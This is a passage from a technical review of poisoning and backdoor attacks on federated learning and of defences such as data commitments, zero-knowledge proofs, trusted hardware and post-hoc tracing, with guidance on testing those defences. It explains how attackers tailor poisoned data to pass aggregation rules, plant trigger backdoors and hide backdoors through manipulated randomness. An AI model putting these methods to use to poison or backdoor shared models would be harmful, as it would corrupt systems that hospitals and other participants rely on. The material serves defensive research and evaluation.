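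Several other backdoors still worked well on images and text, and one called EdgeCase remained consistently effective on Texas100, a table of hospital records. EdgeCase is one of the "tail" backdoors, which target rare kinds of input. An unusual honest client would also hold rare inputs, so EdgeCase's poisoned data may be among the hardest to distinguish from honest data.

Part of the argument about random selection is also too optimistic. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, because each client has a 10% chance of being selected per round. That figure applies to a single client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one selected in about 67% of rounds, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

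Other researchers dispute that attackers control so few clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that a 10% malicious share is realistic because an attacker can simulate users or hire a botnet. Xie and colleagues note that a laptop can imitate many phones with standard Android emulators. Even 5% may be enough. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round, and measured the damage on Purchase under SignGuard, another robust rule. The attack impact score was 22.47 with 5% malicious clients and 73.22 with 20%.

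The disagreement is largely about how hard it is for an attacker to control a client. If the attacker has to break into a real phone for each one, controlling 5% of a billion clients is infeasible. If it can create clients in software, a large honest population offers less protection. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member already makes up 10% of the clients, however hard it is to control one.

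### Evidence from outside the client

If neither the data nor the update reveals whether a client is honest, the aggregator needs evidence from a source other than the client. Current platforms offer little such evidence. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no stated guarantee against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer robust aggregation rules such as Krum, which use only the updates.

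Outside evidence can come from a trusted dataset, the sensor that recorded the data, the hardware that ran the training, or an investigation after something has gone wrong. Using any of these requires trusting whoever provides the evidence.

### A trusted reference dataset

FLTrust weights each update by its similarity to one computed from the server's small clean dataset, so a high weight shows only that the update agrees with the server's data. The clients have to trust whoever collected that dataset, and the method cannot judge updates based on kinds of cases the dataset lacks. If the dataset contains no miners, an honest hospital with silicosis patients looks as suspicious as a client that fakes such patients' data.

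PoisonedFL also defeated FLTrust. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that on Purchase, where the server had 200 clean examples as reference data, malicious updates received a slightly higher average trust score than honest ones (0.008 versus 0.007).

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, combine a reference dataset with zero-knowledge proofs. In their scheme, Veri-CS-FL, a round works as follows:

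1. The server trains a benchmark model on its clean data and sends it to every client.
2. Each client trains its own model and computes the cosine similarity between the two models.
3. The client sends this score, a digest of its model and a proof that the score is correct.
4. The server asks the clients with the highest scores for their models, checks each against its digest and averages them.

The proof is only 128 bytes, and clients with low scores never have to upload their models. But it certifies only the score, not the data behind the model. Showing that the client trained honestly would require a separate proof, which Wang and colleagues assume exists. Without it, a client could return the benchmark model with a small harmful change and score almost perfectly. The participants must also trust the party that generates the keys for the proofs.

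Wang and colleagues argue that honest updates from unusual clients generally point in roughly the same direction as the benchmark, while malicious ones point sideways or backwards. Their experiments do not test this, because all 20 clients were honest, with different amounts of noise in their data. For the non-IID test, the server's 400 reference examples were also a random sample of the whole dataset. A real server would rarely have such a representative sample, and one that did would need the clients less.

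The check still depends on reference data when clients share control of it. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), each client trains a "judge" model to recognise normal training on a public dataset, and the clients elect one judge by encrypted vote. They then decide on every update by majority vote. This replaces the trusted server, but whoever requests the training supplies the public dataset. Carney and colleagues warn that reference data in an earlier scheme might be unrepresentative or poisoned, and their own public dataset carries the same risk.

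### Data signed at the source

A camera or scanner can hold a secret key and sign each recording at capture. The client commits to the signed recordings and proves in zero knowledge that each carries a valid signature from an approved device. This implements the approved-source proof that *ZKBoost* suggests. The proof certifies that each recording left the device unaltered, so an attacker can no longer train on fabricated images or on images optimised to produce a malicious gradient.

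The aggregator has to trust the manufacturer, the device's protection of its key, and whoever maintains the list of approved devices. Cropping or resizing an image also invalidates its signature, so the client would have to prove that it applied only permitted changes.

The signature covers what the sensor recorded, and an attacker may control what is in front of the sensor. A genuine camera will sign a photograph of a printed picture or a staged scene. For the racing-stripe backdoor, the attacker can photograph real striped cars and falsely label them "bird", because the camera does not sign the label. For a backdoor like the one with hats, the attacker can photograph real cats in real hats and label them correctly.

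Labels need their own signatures. If the radiologist who made each diagnosis signs it, the mining hospital can show signatures that an attacker with invented labels lacks, so the two no longer send the same messages. The aggregator must then trust the radiologist, and a client can still leave out genuine recordings that do not suit it.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the device's owner alter it. The processor signs a digest of the program with a key that the manufacturer installed. If a client trains inside such an environment, the aggregator can check that the approved program produced the update. This avoids the need for a zero-knowledge proof of training, which can take minutes or hours.

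A trusted execution environment certifies the computation but doesn't check the data, so it stops fake commitment attacks but not honest commitment attacks. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the chip's resistance to tampering. Wang and colleagues prefer zero-knowledge proofs partly because these proofs don't tie clients to particular hardware. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only Huawei's includes trusted execution environments, as a privacy feature.

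*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even when a check confirms that the training ran as prescribed. Verifying a client's training is therefore not enough if the client supplies the randomness, which is another reason to take the random seed from outside the client's control.

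Attestation may be more useful for proving that a client is a real phone and not an emulator. This makes each client more expensive for an attacker, which brings the attacker closer to the one that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. An attacker with many real phones would still pass the check.

### Proofs about the distribution of the data

A client can also prove that its committed data has a general property without revealing the data, for example that no image occurs twice or that each label makes up between 5% and 15% of the examples. A ban on duplicates would stop the clinic with 40 scans from committing to ten copies of each. The aggregator has to trust the proof system and whoever chose the property.

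Poisoned data can also satisfy such a property. If all ten digits are equally common, shifting every label by one leaves each label at 10% of the data, so the proof is still valid. An honest client may fail the same test. A chest clinic in a mining region might have silicosis in 30% of its scans, and widening the permitted range to admit the clinic also admits more attackers. The property is another rejection threshold, and the proof only ensures that clients report truthfully whether they meet it.

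### Tracing the poison afterwards

The remaining option is to accept that some poisoned data will get in and to trace its source after the model makes errors. *UTrace* (2024) does this for models that several servers train together in secure computation, on data that none of them can read alone. It takes a wrong prediction, compares its gradient with those of the training examples, and gives each data owner a responsibility score based on that owner's most relevant examples.

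Commitments could not stop the attack, but they are still useful in federated learning because the data stay with the clients. A client that committed to its dataset before training cannot later give investigators a clean one instead. It can refuse to open the commitment or claim to have deleted the data, so the rules would have to treat either as a failed audit, for instance by making the client forfeit a deposit.

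Tracing can show that a client's data influenced a particular error, but not whether the client intended it. It depends on somebody noticing the error, which a backdoor with a secret trigger is meant to prevent, and on trust in whoever runs the investigation. If the shared model misses a case of tuberculosis, the mining hospital and its imitator would receive the same score, since their data are identical. But the investigators would then have only two clients to examine, and could ask each for the patient records behind its labels.

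## How to test these attacks separately from other threats

No single check stops both commitment-level attacks, so testers have to report a separate result for each. Suppose a scheme stops every fake commitment attack and 20% of honest commitment attacks. If 90% of the attacks in a test are fake commitments, the scheme stops 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20%, or 92%, of them overall. If the proportions are reversed, it stops 28%. The combined score depends mainly on which attacks the tester chose. An attacker who knows the scheme will use honest commitments every time, and the scheme will then stop only 20% of the attacks.

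Published results show the same effect. In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences using a benchmark called FLPoison. They tested each pair on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table shows averages for handwritten digits. "Attack success" is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

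| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Attack success under data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |

Norm clipping, which shortens any update that exceeds a bound, works about as well as FLAME against model poisoning but hardly better than no defence against data poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues keep these results in separate tables, but they also rank defences against data poisoning by a single score. The score is the sum of the share of normal accuracy that the model keeps and the share of attacks that fail, so a perfect defence scores 2. A defence that preserves all of the model's accuracy but lets a backdoor work 25% of the time scores 1.75, the same as one that stops every backdoor but loses a quarter of the accuracy, although few operators would consider the two equally good.

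### Five attacks to run

A tester can run the five attacks below one at a time and record which part of the scheme responds.

| Attack | What the client commits to | When it commits | What the attacker knows | What should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest commitment | The poisoned data it trains on | Before training | The task and its own data | A comparison of clients' data, or outside evidence |
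| Fake commitment, training on other data | Clean data | Before training | The task and its own data | A proof of training, an audit, or a test of the model on the committed data |
| Fake commitment, update written directly | Clean data | Before training | The current model and, at worst, the honest updates | A proof of training or an audit; a norm bound limits the damage |
| Colluding mixture | Whatever helps the group, including absurd data for decoys | Before training, after agreeing on a plan | Everything any member knows | The rule that compares or ranks clients |
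| Attack tailored to the rule | Whatever is most likely to pass | As late as the protocol allows | The rule, its thresholds and the audit rate | The check that the attacker is trying to pass |

Honest commitments are best tested alongside fake ones in which the client trained on data other than the data it committed to, using the same update for both. The tester flips one client's labels, trains on the flipped data and saves the update. The client then submits this update once with a commitment to the flipped data, which is honest, and once with a commitment to the clean data, which is fake. Krum, the median and a norm bound use only the updates, so they must treat both submissions alike, and any difference in the results comes from the part of the scheme that uses the commitment.

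A proof of training should accept an honest commitment to poisoned data. If it doesn't, the implementation has a fault that will probably affect honest clients too.

Another useful control is an honest client with exactly the same data as the attacker. The scheme should reject both equally often, as with the mining hospital and its imitator. If it rejects the attacker more often, the simulation has probably given the defence information that a real aggregator would lack. Lesaignoux and colleagues openly provided such information by giving Krum the true number of malicious clients in every run, because the rule needs an estimate of that number.

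If the protocol lets clients make a new data commitment in every round, testers should repeat the runs with this allowed, because results for a fixed dataset are weak evidence about an attacker that can replace its data.

How much the attacker should know depends partly on what is realistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by objective, knowledge and capability, and consider only two combinations practical against production systems. One is a data poisoner that has no access to the model and prepares its data in advance, and the other is a model poisoner that knows the model's parameters and acts during training. These closely match the honest commitment attack and the directly written update in the table.

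A data poisoner can still tailor its attack to the rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that flipping more labels increases the length of the update, so their attacker adjusts the amount of flipped data until the update gets past the defence. Against FedCom, an attacker could do the same with its data summary, adding poison until its score is just above the expected median. Against random audits, it would concentrate the attack in a single round. The tester should search for the best attack on each scheme separately, since one fixed attack may work much better against some schemes than others.

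For the colluding mixture, the tester also has to vary how the attackers divide the work. With eight malicious clients, for example, from zero to seven could serve as decoys. The tester should report the worst result, because the attackers can choose the division.

### What to measure

Each run needs at least five results: the model's accuracy on clean data, the attack's success rate, the share of attackers the scheme missed, the share of honest clients it excluded, and the scheme's overhead.

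Attack success can mean that a malicious update passed the check or that it did harm. OPFL's tests counted an attack as successful only if the update did both. Su and colleagues also report how many honest steps OPFL rejects, because a verifier that rejected everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

They include a run without any defence as well, which shows how strong the attack is. In the tailored attack on Qwen3, the larger of their two language models, only 35% of attacks succeeded at the most effective strength when nothing stopped them. A norm bound that reduced this to 7% therefore did less than the 7% alone would suggest. Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. If none of 200 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%, since

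$$(1-0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05 .$$

Experiments need to report missed attackers and excluded honest clients separately. Suppose there are 80 ordinary honest clients, 10 honest clients with unusual data, and 10 attackers. A filter that rejects eight attackers and nine of the unusual clients classifies 89 of the 100 clients correctly, one fewer than a filter that accepts everyone. It excludes 10% of honest clients overall but 90% of those with unusual data.

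Lesaignoux and colleagues report this kind of combined figure. Under the Min-sum attack, with three malicious clients among 30, their filter scores 91%, only one point more than accepting everyone. With 12 malicious clients, it scores 81%, well above the 60% for accepting everyone, but its six or so errors could mean that it accepted half of the attackers or rejected a third of the honest clients.

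Overall accuracy can also hide the harm to unusual clients. If the model in the 100-client example scores 90% on the ordinary clients' data and 40% on the unusual clients' data, the average over honest clients is still 84%. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting accuracy for each client and, especially when some classes are rare, for each class. For the mining hospital, that would mean reporting how often the model recognises silicosis in its patients.

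Evaluations should measure a defense's running time in the same configuration as its attack results. Su and colleagues measured OPFL's 0% attack success when auditing every attacked step, but its 98.6-fold speedup when auditing 1% of steps. Both figures are correct, but no single configuration achieves both.

### Threats that need their own tests

Some attacks on federated learning involve commitments but are unrelated to whether a client trained on its committed data. Each concerns a different security property and needs its own test.

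| Threat | Property | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating aggregator | Aggregation soundness: the result follows from the submissions and the published rule | Use only honest clients; let the aggregator omit, replace or reweight an update, and see whether verification fails |
| Replayed or swapped commitment | Binding to one message, client and round | Resubmit an old commitment, copy another client's, or try to open one to different data |
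| Many false identities | Each real participant counts once | Try to register extra clients, and measure what each accepted one costs |
| Dropouts | The round finishes, and honest clients suffer no penalty | Disconnect honest clients before and after each message |
| Privacy attack | Hiding, or a limit on what each observer learns | Try to reconstruct or distinguish honest clients' data from what that observer sees |

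Testing these threats together with commitment-level attacks can make a scheme seem to stop attacks it can't detect. Suppose 30 attackers copy one clean commitment and send updates trained on flipped labels. A server that rejects duplicate commitments would stop all 30 without checking any update against the committed data. The result would look like complete protection against fake commitments, but an attacker with 30 different clean datasets would get past this check.

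Lesaignoux and colleagues prove aggregation soundness, and testing the code with a cheating aggregator can add evidence that it implements the protocol correctly. To counter false identities, they suggest anonymous signatures that reveal when the same key signs twice in one round. This limits each key to one submission per round, but whoever issues the keys still has to prevent one person from obtaining several.

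FoolsGold, one of the defences in FLPoison, tries to detect false identities by assuming that clients under one attacker's control send unusually similar updates, while honest clients with non-IID data send more varied ones. In the digit tests with data poisoning, accuracy under FoolsGold averaged 49.9%, compared with 89.6% for the plain mean. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor performance across settings to parameters that don't adapt to new data. A defence against false identities can therefore lower accuracy itself, and a test limited to false identities might miss this.

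A privacy test has to specify who is trying to recover the data. The protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues hides individual updates from the public and from other clients, but the aggregator sees them all. Trying to reconstruct data from the public proofs would therefore test one of the protocol's privacy guarantees, which do not cover attempts by the aggregator.

Dropouts are harder to separate from attacks. A client whose connection fails during an audit looks the same as one that refuses to open its commitment. If the protocol confiscates the deposit in both cases, the test should count how many honest clients lose theirs. But if a client withdraws because the random seed doesn't suit its attack, the test should classify the withdrawal as an attack tailored to the rule.

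Honest mistakes can also resemble commitment-level attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists bugs in data preparation, noisy labels and unreliable clients as non-malicious failures. If a bug crops a client's images after the client has committed to them, its update will not match its commitment, just as in a fake commitment attack. A client with many mislabelled images may look like an honest commitment attacker. A test should include some clients with these faults and count them separately from attackers, because it may be right to exclude their updates but is harder to justify taking their deposits.

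The same survey warns that privacy protections can make failures and attacks harder to detect. The tester should therefore use the same privacy protections that the deployed system will use.

### What three published evaluations cover

The table compares tests of two schemes in which clients commit to their data or a summary of it with tests of the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, in which clients commit only to updates.

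| Test | FedCom | OPFL | Lesaignoux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, honest commitment | Label flipping and back-gradient | Out of scope | Label flipping, without a data commitment |
| Clean commitment, training on other data | Label flipping and back-gradient | Label flipping | Does not apply |
| Update written directly | Random noise and the Krum attack | Reused, reversed and scaled gradients | Five attacks |
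| Colluding mixture of attacks | None | None | None |
| Attack tailored to the scheme's rule | None | Yes | None |
| Honest clients or steps rejected | Not reported | Reported separately | Combined with missed attackers |
| Cheating aggregator | None | Assumes an honest committee | Security proof |

Zhao and colleagues plot honest and fake commitments separately but merge them in their summary table. The table's single FedCom column has one tick for label flipping and one for back-gradient, so someone who reads only the table cannot tell which kind of commitment the attacker made. Merging them is harmless here because both curves stayed high, but if a scheme performed very differently under honest and fake commitments, the same layout would hide the main result.

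FedCom's tests included one measure of attack success. For the data-poisoning attacks, Zhao and colleagues tested the final model on both poisoned and clean data. A model that scores well on digits with shifted labels has learned what the attacker wanted, so both results together are more informative than clean accuracy alone. A similar test with trigger images would have covered backdoors.

OPFL's evaluation doesn't test honest commitments, though doing so would take little extra work. Reporting that OPFL accepts them, next to the 0% for fake commitments, would keep readers from mistaking OPFL's "label flip" result for protection against data poisoning.

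OPFL has the strongest test of an informed attacker. For each verification rule they compared, Su and colleagues built a separate attack designed to pass that rule. They also tried changing only the 1% or 10% of gradient entries with the most effect on the model's error, in case a few large changes could get past limits on the overall distribution. These attacks succeeded up to 43.0% and 56.5% of the time without verification, and never succeeded with OPFL. The comparison used only simplified acceptance rules from the rival schemes, so it does not test their full protocols.

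Lesaignoux and colleagues properly separate poisoned updates from the cheating aggregator, but they average the loss of accuracy from poisoning over six attacks, several shares of malicious clients and three datasets. Lomar, one of the defences they compare, loses 10.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.7. This average doesn't reflect its results on handwritten characters, where it did well under Mimic, Min-max and Min-sum but collapsed under LIE.

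### Evaluation faults and current benchmarks

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised evaluations in this field for assuming implausibly large shares of malicious clients. They also found that simply limiting how much data each client can contribute was highly effective against data poisoning. If a commitment scheme enforces such a limit, much of its success may come from the limit, so testers should compare the scheme with the limit alone.

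Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, then reviewed the experimental set-ups of 50 papers on defences. Their 2025 survey, also of 50 papers, identified six common faults:

| Fault | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST digits, which are hard to poison | About 30% of papers |
| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% |
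| Using an algorithm that learns slowly | About 40% |
| Ignoring systems with thousands of clients or more | Only 24% tested such systems |
| Using simple attacks | About 40% |
| Reporting only overall accuracy | Only 4% reported results per client |

FedCom's evaluation avoids some of these faults by using non-IID data, a second dataset and FedAvg. But it has only 20 clients and reports no per-client accuracy. Two of its four attacks, random noise and label flipping, are also among those that Khan and colleagues consider too simple.

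The training algorithm can also favour one commitment-level attack over the other. The slow algorithm in the table is FedSGD, in which each client takes a single gradient step per round. In the FLPoison tests, model poisoning, where the attacker writes the update directly, did more damage under FedSGD. Most data-poisoning attacks, particularly targeted ones, were stronger when clients trained for several steps per round. An evaluation that uses only FedSGD may therefore make directly written updates look relatively more dangerous than honest commitments to poisoned data. OPFL's tests use single steps, so they would need to be repeated for FedAvg, in which clients take several.

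Faulty attack code can distort results too. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that the official code for several attacks contains bugs that exaggerate the attacks' success. It also reports inconsistent settings and unrealistic assumptions about attackers across the literature. BackFed and FLPoison are both meant to provide shared, checked code, which would solve part of this problem.

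None of FLPoison's 17 defences requires clients to commit to their data or prove their training. The classification of defences by Khan and colleagues has no category for such schemes either, because it covers only servers that know nothing about clients' data or hold a small dataset of their own. There appears to be no public benchmark that separates honest from fake commitments.

FLPoison's own division into data and model poisoning does not separate these attacks from other threats. Five of the seven attacks in its data-poisoning results are hybrids, which also alter the training or the finished update. A proof of training should stop those five. It would not stop label flipping or BadNets if the client committed to the poisoned data. BadNets adds a trigger to some images, changes their labels and then trains as usual.

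BadNets had the highest average success rate of the benchmark's seven targeted attacks on both datasets, at 73.3% on digits and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Proofs of training would therefore not affect the most successful attack. FLPoison is modular, so researchers could add a commitment step and run BadNets once with clean commitments and once with poisoned ones.
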